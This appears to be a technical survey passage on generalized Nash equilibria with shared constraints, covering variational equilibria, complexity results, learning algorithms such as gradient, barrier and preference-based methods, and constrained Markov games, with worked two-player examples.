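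A game can have many normalised equilibria for the same weights, but a small change in the costs can leave only one. Suppose two players minimise −x1 and −x2 subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ x1 and x2 ≥ 0. With equal weights, every point on the line segment from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) is a normalised equilibrium, because both players always have the same marginal cost. Adding (ε/2)x1² to player 1's cost and ε·x2² to player 2's leaves only (2/3, 1/3) for any small ε > 0.

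The third condition is weaker than Rosen's because it requires a matrix to be nonsingular rather than positive definite. For example, with the same constraints and the costs −x1 + x1·x2 and −x2 + x1·x2/2, each cost is linear in the player's own choice, so a_1 = a_2 = 0 and diagonal strict concavity fails for all weights. With equal weights, the normalised equilibria are (1, 0), (2/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2). All three are nondegenerate and therefore isolated. If r_1 is at most half of r_2, only (1/2, 1/2) remains, and if r_1 is at least one and a half times r_2, only (1, 0) remains.

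Working with KKT points matters when C is not convex. Suppose the two robots at the crossing have the costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)² and the safety rule x1·x2 ≤ 0.15, with both probabilities between 0 and 1. The equilibria are the points on the curve x1·x2 = 0.15 with x1 between 0.3 and 1. None of them solves the variational inequality over C, because the curve bends inward and moving along it to one of its endpoints, (1, 0.15) or (0.15, 1), lowers F(x)·y. But at about (0.942, 0.159) both multipliers equal about 0.72, so this point is a nondegenerate normalised KKT point as well as a GNE.

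### Joint deviations

Facchinei and Kanzow call variational equilibria "more socially stable" than other equilibria. Their argument compares two cones. The tangent cone of C at x contains, roughly, the directions in which the players can move together without leaving C. The internal cone is the smallest closed convex cone that contains every feasible change by a single player. It lies inside the tangent cone and can be much smaller. A point x is a GNE exactly when F(x)·d ≥ 0 for every d in the internal cone with x + d in C. At a variational equilibrium, the inequality holds for every d in the tangent cone.

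At any equilibrium (α, 1 − α) of the two-player game, a player acting alone can only reduce their own choice, so the internal cone consists of the directions in which neither player's choice rises. The tangent cone also contains (1, −1), in which player 2 gives capacity to player 1. At (0.6, 0.4) the pseudo-gradient is (−0.8, −0.2), so this transfer lowers player 1's cost at a rate of 0.8 per unit and raises player 2's at a rate of 0.2, and the total falls at a rate of 0.6. If both costs are in euros, player 1 could pay player 2 half a euro per unit and both would be better off. At (3/4, 1/4) player 1's saving and player 2's loss are both 1/2 per unit, so there is nothing to gain from a trade in either direction.

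The size of the possible gain measures how far an equilibrium is from being variational. For x in C, let

V(x) = max over y in C of Σ_i [J_i(x) − J_i(y_i, x_-i)].

Each term is what player i would save by moving from x_i to y_i if the others did not move. V is never negative on C, and it is zero exactly at the variational equilibria. In the example, V(α, 1 − α) = 2(α − 3/4)². Facchinei and Kanzow remark that V can also be used to define variational equilibria when the costs are not differentiable.

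An equilibrium that is stable in this sense may not be stable against agreements between the players, because both F and V ignore the effect of one player's move on the others' costs. In Harker's example the only variational equilibrium is (5, 9), where the costs are −25 and −81. If both players cut their choices by one, to (4, 8), the costs fall to about −34.7 and −90. The argument is most convincing when the players affect each other only through the shared constraint, as in the two-player game.

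### The variational equilibrium as a refinement

Game theorists often narrow a large set of equilibria by adding a requirement. Kulkarni (2011), in *Generalized Nash games with shared constraints*, calls a subset of the equilibria a refinement if it is non-empty whenever the full set is non-empty. Showing that the variational equilibrium is a refinement therefore means proving that a game with a GNE also has a variational one.

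If C is convex and compact and the costs are smooth, and convex in each player's own choice, a variational equilibrium always exists. If C is unbounded, there may be none, even when GNEs exist. Suppose two players have the costs −x1 and −2x2 under the limit x1 + x2 ≤ 1, with no lower bounds. Every point on the line x1 + x2 = 1 is a GNE, because neither player can increase its own variable without breaking the limit. But the players' multipliers differ (1 and 2) at every point on the line, so no GNE is variational. Each transfer of one unit from player 1 to player 2 lowers the sum of the costs by 1, and the players can repeat it indefinitely.

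A lower bound changes this. If neither choice can be negative, (0, 1) is variational, because the multiplier on player 1's own lower bound makes up the difference. With a lower bound of −100, the variational equilibrium is (−100, 101), so a modeller who adds a bound for convenience is also choosing the equilibrium. The weights 2 and 1 would instead make every point on the line a normalised equilibrium. In the game where two players with costs x1 and x2 must choose equal numbers, every (t, t) is a GNE. Without lower bounds, though, that game has no normalised equilibrium, because lowering both choices together reduces the weighted sum of costs whatever the weights.

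Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *On the variational equilibrium as a refinement of the generalized Nash equilibrium*, give sufficient conditions for a game with a GNE to have a variational one, and show that for certain games the conditions are also necessary. They use the Brouwer degree, which counts the zeros of a continuous function in a bounded region, each with a sign, so that small changes to the function do not affect the total. The degree is defined only if the function has no zeros on the region's boundary. If the degree is nonzero, the function has a zero in the region.

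Kulkarni and Shanbhag prove that two functions have the same degree, one whose zeros are the GNEs and one whose zeros are the variational equilibria. So if the degree for GNEs is non-zero in some region, that region also contains a variational equilibrium. The presence of a GNE does not guarantee this, because the degree may still be zero. They also extend the theory to choices and multipliers taken together.

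We can check the equality in the game with costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)². Take a step of −F(x) from x, project the result back onto C, and subtract it from x. The difference is zero exactly at the variational equilibria. Projecting onto K(x) instead gives a function whose zeros are the GNEs:

q(x) = (max(2x1 − 2, x1 + x2 − 1), max(2x2 − 1, x1 + x2 − 1)).

The function for C has a single zero, (3/4, 1/4), where its Jacobian has a positive determinant, so its degree on a large disc is 1. The zeros of q fill the segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0), so we count the solutions of q(x) = (0, −0.1) instead, which gives the same degree. The only solution is (1, −0.1), where the determinant is also positive, so the degree of q is 1 as well.

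In the game with costs −x1 and −2x2, the equilibria form an infinite line. Any bounded region that contains one of them also has one on its boundary, so the degree for GNEs is undefined on that region and the theory does not guarantee that a variational equilibrium exists.

In the economic argument for the variational equilibrium, the multipliers are prices that an administrator charges for the shared resource (Kulkarni 2019, *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria*). A GNE with unequal multipliers requires a different price for each player, so the administrator must be able to tell the players apart. If the players are anonymous, only a uniform price is possible, and the outcome is a variational equilibrium. If the prices are in money, the units of cost are also fixed, because doubling player 2's cost then means that player 2 would pay twice as much. This argument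 does not show that equal prices are fair.

An argument for equal multipliers is weaker if the constraint became shared only because a modeller rewrote the game. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games*, study firms that each anticipate how a market will respond to all the firms' decisions. They impose every firm's constraints on all the firms, which makes existence easier to prove. Equilibria of the original game remain equilibria of the new one, but they can differ from those with a common multiplier. Suppose that in the two-player game the limit x1 + x2 ≤ 1 originally applies only to player 1. Player 2 takes 1/2, player 1 takes what is left, and (1/2, 1/2) is the only equilibrium. If the limit applies to both players, (1/2, 1/2) remains an equilibrium, with player 2's multiplier equal to zero, but the variational equilibrium is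 (3/4, 1/4).

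## Which learning rules converge, and to which equilibrium?

Efficient learning rules exist for monotone games and potential games with shared constraints, and for some games with quadratic costs. A shared constraint usually allows many equilibria, so the rule, the starting point and the step sizes determine which one the players reach. Outside these classes, even finding a feasible joint choice can be too hard for any efficient method.

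### Games that are too hard

A learner that starts from infeasible choices must first find feasible ones. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite a 1986 result by Witsenhausen, which implies that finding them is NP-hard for two players whose constraints involve only products of their choices, so no efficient algorithm is known for the general case.

A short argument shows where the difficulty comes from. Take any network of nodes and links. Player 1 chooses a number a_u between −1 and 1 for every node u, and player 2 chooses b_u in the same range. The shared constraint is

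Σ (a_u − a_v)(b_u − b_v) ≥ 4k, summed over all links between nodes u and v.

This constraint is linear in each player's own numbers. Since a product is at most the average of the two squares, the sum is at most the larger of Σ(a_u − a_v)² and Σ(b_u − b_v)². Both sums are convex, so each reaches its maximum at a point where every number is −1 or 1. At such a point, each link contributes 4 if its ends have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. A feasible point therefore exists exactly when the nodes can be split into two groups with at least k links between them. Deciding this is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so algorithms for games with playerwise convex constraints usually assume a feasible starting point.

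Even with a feasible start, an equilibrium can be hard to find. In a min-max game, player 1 minimises f(x1, x2) and player 2 maximises it. If f is convex in x1 and concave in x2, and the players share a jointly convex constraint, the game is monotone and efficient methods solve it. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) prove in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* that the problem becomes PPAD-hard if each player has a different constraint, even if f is linear in each player's choice and a fixed error is acceptable. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, typically because of a fixed-point theorem such as Brouwer's, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it.

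The first step is to prove that a certain variational inequality is PPAD-hard. Given a map F(z) = Dz + c, the problem is to find a point z in a cube such that F(z)·(y − z) ≥ 0 for every y in the cube. An efficient method for solving it would also find Nash equilibria in polymatrix games, where each player plays separate two-player games against several others, and finding those equilibria is PPAD-hard. The second step is to write the variational inequality as a game in which player 1 chooses x1 from the cube to minimise f(x1, x2) = x1·F(x2), and player 2 must choose x2 = x1. At an equilibrium, x1 minimises x1·F(x2) over the cube with x2 held fixed. Because x2 equals x1, this means that x1 solves the variational inequality. An efficient method for finding equilibria of such games would therefore solve this PPAD-hard problem.

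The copying rule binds only player 2. If it also bound player 1, every pair of equal choices would be an equilibrium, and finding one would be trivial.

Jordan and Kamgarpour also credit this hardness result to Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*. However, that paper treats convex-concave games as solvable, and its hardness results are for functions f that are neither convex in x1 nor concave in x2. Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is NP-hard. Approximate local equilibria, at which no player gains much by a small move, exist if the moves are small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete even when the shared constraints are linear. Any method that uses only values and gradients of f can need a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of variables. By contrast, gradient descent can find an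 approximate local minimum of one function with a number of evaluations that grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

Bernasconi and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a much simpler function, f(x1, x2) = (x1 − x2)·F(x1), which is quadratic in x1 and linear in x2. The shared constraint keeps each component of x1 within a small distance Δ of the same component of x2. Both players then want to move roughly against F(x1). When the constraint stops one player from moving a component up or down, the other can still move their own matching component in that direction. So a local equilibrium again gives an approximate solution of the variational inequality.

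*Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (2021) shows that if one player moves first, finding the leader's best choice is NP-hard even when f is strongly convex in x1 and strongly concave in x2. For example, let f = x1·Ax1 − x2·Bx2 with A and B positive definite, and again force x2 = x1. The leader then minimises x1·(A − B)x1, which can be any quadratic function, and minimising a non-convex quadratic over a box is NP-hard.

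### Gradient methods for monotone games

For a jointly convex game, the simplest gradient method moves x a small step against the pseudo-gradient and returns to the nearest point of C:

x ← nearest point of C to x − γF(x).

The fixed points of this update are exactly the variational equilibria. If the game is strongly monotone, meaning that (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is at least a fixed positive multiple of |x − y|², the method converges when the step size γ is small enough.

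Monotonicity alone does not guarantee that gradient steps converge. In the min-max game f = x1·x2, where both choices are single numbers, the equilibrium is (0, 0). Each gradient step with step size γ rotates the joint choice around this point and multiplies its distance from it by √(1 + γ²), so the joint choice spirals outwards. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them for a step from the original point. This multiplies the distance by √(1 − γ² + γ⁴), which is below 1 for any γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1/2, the factors are about 1.12 for the plain method and 0.90 for the extragradient method.

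Jordan and colleagues use mirror-prox, an accelerated relative of this method, inside their penalty methods for games with linear coupling constraints. Each constraint may apply to any group of players. By their bounds, reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes about 100 times as much computation in a monotone game and about 10 times as much in a strongly monotone one.

Newton's method can be much faster, but only close to a solution. *Newton Methods in Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Liu and Kolmanovsky, 2024) applies it to the players' combined KKT equations. Near a quasi-regular solution, where every version of the Jacobian is nonsingular, the error after each step is at most proportional to the square of the previous error. In a test with three agents who repeatedly plan ahead, each with their own constraint, seven iterations per time step were enough to solve the game.

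Shared constraints usually violate quasi-regularity if each player has their own multiplier. In the game with costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)² and the shared constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the constraint gives two equal rows in the Jacobian, so none of the equilibria is quasi-regular. If the players have a common multiplier, the Jacobian has only one such row and is nonsingular at (3/4, 1/4). Liu and Kolmanovsky therefore treat the variational equilibrium separately and recommend methods for ordinary games in that case.

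### Learning when players see only their costs

In many applications, players do not know their own cost functions or their gradients. A power producer in an electricity market, for example, sees its profit after each round but not the function that determines it. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games*, give a method for this setting, assuming that the game is strongly monotone and the shared constraints are linear. After each round, every player observes their own cost and the values of the shared constraints, g(x), but not the other players' choices.

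The method adds a fictitious "dual player" who holds one multiplier λ for each shared constraint. Every round t has four steps.

1. Each player draws a random point near their current base choice and plays it, or the nearest point in their own choice set.
2. Each player observes their cost and g(x).
3. From these values, each player estimates the gradient of J_i + λ·g and moves their base choice a small step against it.
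4. The dual player replaces λ with max(0, λ + γ_t(g(x) − ε_tλ)), where γ_t is the step size and ε_t is a small positive number that shrinks over time.

A player can estimate the gradient of its cost from a single cost value by randomly displacing its action, multiplying the resulting cost by the displacement, and dividing by the displacement's variance. On average this gives roughly the right slope, but the estimates become extremely noisy when the displacements are small. Using the difference between two cost values at nearby points reduces the noise, because that difference is small.

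Tatarenko and Kamgarpour prove that the error after t rounds shrinks roughly as 1/t^(1/4) with one cost value per round and as 1/t^(1/2) with two. Cutting the error bound to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. The exponents improve to about 4/15 and 4/7 if the equilibrium is an interior point.

The dual player's cost is linear in λ, so the game with the dual player is monotone but not strongly monotone. The term ε_tλ makes it strongly monotone but introduces a small error. In the two-player example, a fixed ε gives λ = 1/(2(1 + ε)), so at ε = 0.1 the players choose about (0.773, 0.273) and exceed the limit by 0.045. As ε tends to zero, their choices approach (3/4, 1/4).

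### Quadratic costs without monotonicity

If the costs are quadratic and all the constraints are linear equations, the KKT conditions are linear. Tatarenko and Hacker (2025) use this in *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in Non-Monotone Games with Quadratic Costs*, for games in which each player has their own equations. The KKT conditions are then Gz + e = 0, where z contains all the choices and multipliers, and z solves them exactly when |Gz + e|² is zero. This function is convex even if the game is far from monotone.

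It also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, meaning that the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the remaining error. Gradient descent therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the error in every step. If players observe only their costs and how far they violate their own constraints, a randomised version has an error of order 1/t. It needs four joint choices per round and an aggregator to add up the players' measurements and send back the totals.

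These results assume that an equilibrium exists, and they do not extend to capacity limits, because the KKT conditions for inequalities require each multiplier or its slack to be zero, which is not a linear equation. Each player moves to reduce everybody's KKT error instead of simply pursuing its own interests, so the method is better suited to a team computing an equilibrium than to rivals who learn.

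When there are many equilibria, plain gradient descent on |Gz + e|² goes to the solution nearest to its starting point. Every step is a combination of the rows of G, and these are perpendicular to all directions along the solution set. Suppose that in the two-player example both players must satisfy x1 + x2 = 1 exactly. The solutions are then

(x1, x2, λ_1, λ_2) = (α, 1 − α, 2 − 2α, 2α − 1),

where α can be any number. The nearest one to the origin has α = 0.7, so a search that starts with all values at zero ends at (0.7, 0.3). If it starts at the players' preferred choices, (1, 1/2), with zero multipliers, it ends at (3/4, 1/4).

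### A barrier method for potential games

Jordan and Kamgarpour give a learning rule for potential games whose shared constraints are only playerwise convex, the setting of their existence theorem. Each player adds a penalty that grows without bound near the edge of the feasible region, so player i's cost becomes

J_i(x) − η Σ_j log(−g_j(x)), with a small η > 0.

In every round, all players simultaneously move a step of length γ against their own gradient of this cost and project the result onto their own choice set. They need to know the gradient of their own cost, and the values of the constraints and their gradients in the player's own variables. They do not see one another's choices.

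The rule works because the game is still a potential game after the same barrier is added to every player's cost. If P is the original potential, the new one is P − η Σ_j log(−g_j(x)). The players' separate steps therefore together make one ordinary gradient step on the new potential.

The step size has to keep the joint choice feasible although nobody coordinates the moves. Let β be the smallest slack −g_j(x) at the current point. With N players and m constraints, the rule is

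γ = min( β/(2NL²), 1/S ), where S = M√N + 2ηmM/β + 4ηmL²/β².

Here L bounds how fast the costs and constraints change, and M bounds how fast their gradients change. The first term keeps the next point feasible, and the second keeps the step short where the barrier is steep. Every player observes the constraint values, so all players can compute the same γ.

The steps become very short close to a constraint. In the two-player example with choices between 0 and 1, L and M can both be set to 2. With η = 0.01, the step size is 0.0625 at (0, 0), where the slack is 1. It is about fifty times smaller, about 0.0012, near the final point, where the slack is about 0.019.

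To reach an ε-approximate equilibrium, at which no player can gain more than ε, Jordan and Kamgarpour set η = ε and prove that order ε⁻³ rounds are enough. Near a constraint, the slack and the step size are both of order ε. If the current point is not yet accurate enough, the gradient is at least of order ε, so a step lowers the potential by at least the order of the step size times the squared gradient, which is ε³. Because the potential can fall only by a finite amount, this can happen in only about ε⁻³ rounds. Others had already proved a bound of order ε⁻² for the case without shared constraints.

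The theorem requires exact gradients and a starting point that satisfies every constraint strictly. Near the boundary, there must also be a joint direction that moves away from the constraints at a minimum rate. The theorem guarantees only that at least one round is accurate enough, not necessarily the last. Since every point stays feasible, a run never leaves the connected piece of the region where it starts. In the region with two separate strips, the starting strip determines which of the two equilibria the players approach.

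In the first of two simulations, Jordan and Kamgarpour used the joint-effort game with the constraint x1·x2 ≤ 0.15. The path stayed inside the non-convex region and ended close to its boundary, where neither player could gain noticeably by deviating.

If both coefficients in the payoff are 1/4, the barrier method can approach only the three points on the game's curve of equilibria where the players have equal multipliers: (0.82, 0.18), (0.18, 0.82) and the equal split. Players who start with equal efforts always have equal gradients, so their efforts stay equal and they end at the equal split, the worst point on the curve for both. If their efforts differ slightly at first, the difference grows, and they end near one of the other two points, where the payoff is highest.

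The second simulation is a routing game in which five players each send between 0 and 10 units of traffic along a fixed path. A player earns 42 per unit and has costs that depend on the total traffic on each link of the path. One link can carry at most 2.7 units and another at most 7. Starting from half a unit each, the players reached an approximate equilibrium and stayed within both capacities throughout. Here the potential and the region are both convex, so the method approaches a variational equilibrium as η shrinks.

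### One game, many end points

The game with costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)² and the shared constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 1 is strongly monotone and a potential game, which is why many learning rules converge in it. They converge to different equilibria on the segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0).

| Learning rule | Start or settings | x1 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Best responses in turn, player 1 first | (0, 0) | 1 |
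| Best responses in turn, player 2 first | (0, 0) | 1/2 |
| Small gradient steps in turn, each within the player's own feasible set | (0, 0) | about 2/3 |
| Gradient steps with joint projection onto C | any | 3/4 |
| Separate multipliers, equal steps | initial difference d = λ_1 − λ_2 | (3 − d)/4 |
| Separate multipliers, steps s_1 and s_2 | both multipliers zero | (s_1 + 2s_2)/(2(s_1 + s_2)) |
| One common multiplier | any | 3/4 |
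| Barriers with weights η_1 and η_2, both tending to zero | any strictly feasible point | (η_1 + 2η_2)/(2(η_1 + η_2)) |

In every case x2 = 1 − x1.

When the players take turns choosing best responses from (0, 0), they reach an equilibrium in one round, and whoever moves first gets exactly what they want. If player 1 moves first, they choose 1, which uses up the limit and leaves player 2 at 0. If player 2 moves first, they choose 1/2 and leave 1/2 for player 1. Other starting points give other equilibria. From (0, 0.3), player 1 moves to 0.7 and neither player moves again.

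If both players respond at the same time, the rule fails. From (0, 0) they jump to (1, 1/2), which exceeds the limit. Player 1's best response to 1/2 is 1/2, and player 2's best response to 1 is 0, so they move to (1/2, 0). Their best responses then return them to (1, 1/2), and the cycle repeats forever. Liu and Kolmanovsky note that even best responses with a penalty for moving far from the current choice need extra structure, such as that of a generalised potential game, to converge in a generalised game.

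When each player takes small gradient steps to reduce their own cost, player 1 moves toward 1 and player 2 toward 1/2, and each covers the same fraction of the remaining distance per step. From (0, 0), the joint choice therefore moves along the line x2 = x1/2 until it reaches the shared limit near (2/3, 1/3). The process stops there because both players would like to increase their choices but the limit prevents it.

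Joint projection continues from (2/3, 1/3). At a point on the limit, both choices rise by a gradient step and the projection then subtracts the same amount from each, so the difference D = x1 − x2 becomes D + γ(1 − 2D). The difference settles at 1/2, which gives (3/4, 1/4), so player 2 gives up 1/12 of a unit to player 1. No player would do this alone, so the projection has to come from a coordinator or a shared rule.

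**Separate multipliers.** Suppose each player keeps a private price λ_i for capacity and chooses what is best at that price, so that

x1 = 1 − λ_1/2 and x2 = 1/2 − λ_2/2.

After each round, both raise their price by s times the excess x1 + x2 − 1, or lower it if there is spare capacity. Equal changes leave the difference d = λ_1 − λ_2 as it was at the start. The excess is (1 − λ_1 − λ_2)/2, so the prices stop changing when they sum to 1. For 0 < s < 2 they converge, because every round multiplies the distance of their sum from 1 by 1 − s. Hence λ_1 = (1 + d)/2, and

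x1 = 1 − (1 + d)/4 = (3 − d)/4.

The augmented Lagrangian method also preserves this difference, which is why it ended at (0.6, 0.4) from estimates of 0.6 and 0.

Prices cannot go below zero, and the difference changes if one of them reaches zero. If the prices start at 2 and 0, player 2's price stays at zero while player 1's falls to 1, and the players end at (1/2, 1/2). Any start with d above 1 leads to (1/2, 1/2), which is an end of the segment, and any start with d below −1 leads to (1, 0).

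The equilibrium reached also depends on the step sizes. If both prices start at zero and the players use steps s_1 and s_2, their prices grow in the ratio s_1 to s_2 and stop at s_1/(s_1 + s_2) and s_2/(s_1 + s_2). With steps of 0.3 and 0.1, player 1 ends with 0.625 units. A player with a larger step reacts more strongly to congestion and ends up with less, so each player has a reason to use a small step.

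If both players use the same multiplier λ as their price, the excess is 1/2 − λ, so the price settles at 1/2 from any start and the players choose (3/4, 1/4). Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's method works this way. It needs no central price-setter, because every player observes g(x) and can compute λ alone if all start from the same value. Their term ε_tλ also corrects for different starting values. If each player applied the update to a private multiplier, the difference between two multipliers would be multiplied by 1 − γ_tε_t in every round, and it would vanish as long as ε_t falls slowly enough.

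A quadratic penalty has a similar effect. With (ρ/2)·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)² added to both costs, each player's implied multiplier, ρ times the excess, equals ρ/(2(1 + ρ)). With ρ = 100, the multiplier is about 0.495 and the players choose about (0.752, 0.252).

**Barriers.** Let player i add −η_i log(1 − x1 − x2) to their cost, and let s = 1 − x1 − x2 now denote the slack. The players' gradients are zero when

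2(x1 − 1) + η_1/s = 0 and 2(x2 − 1/2) + η_2/s = 0.

Here η_i/s takes the place of player i's multiplier, so the multipliers are in the ratio η_1 to η_2 whatever the slack s. Adding the equations gives (η_1 + η_2)/s = 1 + 2s. As the weights shrink with their ratio fixed, s tends to 0 and the sum of the multipliers tends to 1. Player 1's multiplier therefore tends to η_1/(η_1 + η_2), and x1 tends to the value in the table, which is 3/4 for equal weights.

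At small but positive weights, the players' choices are slightly below the limit. With η_1 = η_2 = 0.01, they choose about (0.740, 0.240). With η_1 = 0.03 and η_2 = 0.01, they choose about (0.597, 0.366), while the limit is (0.625, 0.375). A player who keeps a larger safety margin thus leaves capacity that the other player takes.

Jordan and Kamgarpour's proof covers only equal weights. With unequal weights, the new costs need not have a common potential, so the players' steps may no longer combine into one gradient step. The example still works because neither player's cost depends on the other's choice.

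Step sizes and barrier weights can therefore act as unintended weights in Rosen's sense, since they fix the ratio of the multipliers. *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* sets this ratio deliberately. Player i's multiplier is a_i times a common one, where the a_i are positive and sum to 1. Varying the a_i produces candidate equilibria for the players to choose from. In the two-player example this gives x1 = 1 − a_1/2, so varying a_1 can produce any point strictly inside the segment.

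### Learning from preferences

The method in *Learning generalized Nash equilibria from pairwise preferences* (Krupa and Bemporad, 2026) uses still less information. It fixes the other agents' choices, shows agent i two of its own possible choices, and records which one the agent prefers. It uses no costs, gradients or best responses, but the constraints are known in advance.

The answers train a substitute cost Ĵ_i for every agent, which is quadratic in the agent's own choice. The predicted probability that agent i prefers a to b is

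1 / (1 + exp((Ĵ_i(a) − Ĵ_i(b))/d)),

where d is small if a and b are close together, so that small differences in cost can still express a clear preference. The method chooses the parameters that make the recorded answers most likely, with a mild penalty on large parameters.

After 50 random comparisons per agent, the method uses the model fitted so far to choose each new comparison. One option comes from an equilibrium of the fitted game, with a bonus for exploring new choices, and the other is the fitted best response plus random noise. The bonus and the noise shrink over time. The noise is deliberately allowed to produce infeasible options, because if the true equilibrium lies on a constraint, the model has to learn that the agent would like to cross it. The user can switch the noise off where asking about an infeasible option makes no sense.

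Krupa and Bemporad do not prove that the method converges, but it worked well in most of their tests. In three control problems with 6, 8 and 12 state variables, they measured the largest squared distance between an agent's learned strategy and its best response. Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 200 reduced this distance from 0.097 to 0.020, from 0.060 to 0.014 and from 0.301 to 0.215, respectively. The method also found good approximate equilibria in two standard test games, one with ten agents, across repeated random runs and several exploration settings.

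When there are many equilibria, the data do not determine which one the method returns. In the two-player example, player 1 always prefers whichever option is closer to 1. Player 1 picks 1.2 over 0.7, so their ideal choice lies above the midpoint, 0.95. More questions can locate the ideal choice as precisely as one likes, but the answers would be the same for the cost 5(x1 − 1)² as for (x1 − 1)², so the scale of the fitted cost comes from the fitting procedure. Because the answers contain no noise, larger costs fit them better, and mainly the penalty on large parameters stops the costs from growing.

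Multiplying a player's cost by a positive constant leaves their best responses unchanged, so the scale of the fitted costs does not matter for finding some equilibrium. But changing one player's scale moves the variational equilibrium, where x1 is 3/4 if the fitted scales are equal and 5/8 if player 2's scale is three times as large as player 1's.

Krupa and Bemporad's algorithm accepts any GNE of the fitted game and computes one with *NashOpt*. By default, this library gives each player separate multipliers and searches for a KKT point from an initial guess, which can affect which equilibrium it finds. According to its documentation, users must set a flag to get a variational equilibrium. The tests would not show whether the equilibrium is variational, because the distance to a best response is zero at every equilibrium. The variational equilibrium would be meaningful only if the questions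 measured costs in a common unit, for example by asking whether a player would pay 10 cents to move from one choice to the other.

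## What changes when the constraint is on expected or long-run costs?

Players who randomise or act repeatedly often face a limit on an average instead of on each choice. For example, a robot may have to keep its probability of collision below 10%, or a factory its expected yearly emissions below a threshold. These averages depend on products of the players' probabilities, so the feasible region is usually not convex. Adding the shared constraint to each player's objective with a Lagrange multiplier works well in convex games, but here it can lead to infeasible play.

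### An expected cost in a two-by-two game

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example in which two players each choose action 1 or action 2 and both receive the same reward.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Reward of each player | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

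Suppose a cost of 1 arises when both players choose action 2, no cost arises otherwise, and the expected cost may not exceed 1/2. If players 1 and 2 independently choose action 2 with probabilities p and q, the shared constraint is pq ≤ 1/2, which has the same form as the safety rule for the two robots at the crossing. In every two-player matrix game, an expected cost is linear in each player's own probabilities but contains products of the two players' probabilities, so the feasible region is always playerwise convex but usually not jointly convex.

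The expected reward is 3 − p − q + 3pq. Player 1 gains from raising p if q is above 1/3 and from lowering it if q is below 1/3, and the same holds for player 2 with p and q swapped. This gives the equilibria (0, 0), with a reward of 3, and (1/3, 1/3), with a reward of 8/3. The other equilibria are all the points on the curve pq = 1/2 from (1/2, 1) to (1, 1/2). On this curve the reward is 3 at the ends and about 3.09 in the middle, where p = q = √½ ≈ 0.71.

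If the players instead incur a cost of 1 whenever their actions differ, again with a limit of 1/2, the constraint becomes (p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) ≥ 0, which describes two squares that touch at a corner. Ordinary cost tables can therefore produce even the awkward regions of the static theory.

### Constrained Markov games

A Markov game extends this to play over time. At each step, all players observe the state and choose actions. The state and the joint action determine each player's cost at that step and the probabilities of the next state. Player i's policy π_i gives a probability distribution over its actions in each state. Player i minimises J_i(π), the expected total cost over H steps. Other versions use a discounted total or a long-run average instead.

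In a constrained Markov game, the players accumulate a second cost c, whose expected total V_c(π) must not exceed a threshold α. An equilibrium is a GNE in which each player chooses a policy.

With more than one step, a player's own constraint can also lose its convexity. Suppose a lone robot passes two junctions and incurs a cost of 1 only if it turns left at both. If it turns left with probability p at the first and r at the second, its expected cost is pr, which is not convex in p and r together. Convexity is restored by describing the robot's behaviour with its occupancy measure, which records how often each pair of state and action occurs. Expected costs are linear in these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a convex set, so each player faces a linear program when the other players' policies are fixed.

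A limit on expected cost allows individual runs to exceed it. In the matrix game with p = q = √½, half of all plays incur the cost. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* considers the stricter rule that the accumulated cost must stay within the budget at all times. Under this rule, with a budget of 1/2, the players could never both choose action 2.

### When does an equilibrium exist?

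Altman and Shwartz proved the basic existence theorem in 2000 for games with finitely many states and actions, where each player may have different constraints. The theorem needs a strong Slater condition, which Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025) state and examine in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*. Under this condition, whatever the joint policy, every player can change their own policy so that all their constraints hold strictly. The response sets are then never empty and vary continuously, as Debreu's theorem requires.

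The condition is plausible if each player can eliminate the cost alone, as in the matrix game, where either player can bring the expected cost to zero by choosing action 1. It is also plausible if each player's cost depends only on their own actions, as with a limit on a transmitter's average power. Ni and colleagues point out that it is often unrealistic for collision constraints, since every vehicle would have to be able to avoid the others however they drove. It also fails for a shared budget that the other players can use up.

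Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, give a way to check the condition. For each player i, they solve a game in which player i minimises the expected constraint cost and the other players, acting as one opponent, maximise it. The condition holds if the value of this game is below α for every player.

Without the condition, there may be no equilibrium. In an example from Ni and colleagues, two players each choose action 1 or 2, and both receive a reward of 1 if player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 2. Player 1's constraint requires the outcome (1, 1) to have probability at least 1/2, and player 2's requires (1, 2) to have probability at least 1/3. At any feasible joint policy, player 2 gains by always choosing 2. This violates player 1's constraint but not player 2's, so no feasible policy is an equilibrium. Ni and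 colleagues therefore call the condition "necessary", but the example shows only that the theorem would be false without it. Many games violate the condition and still have equilibria.

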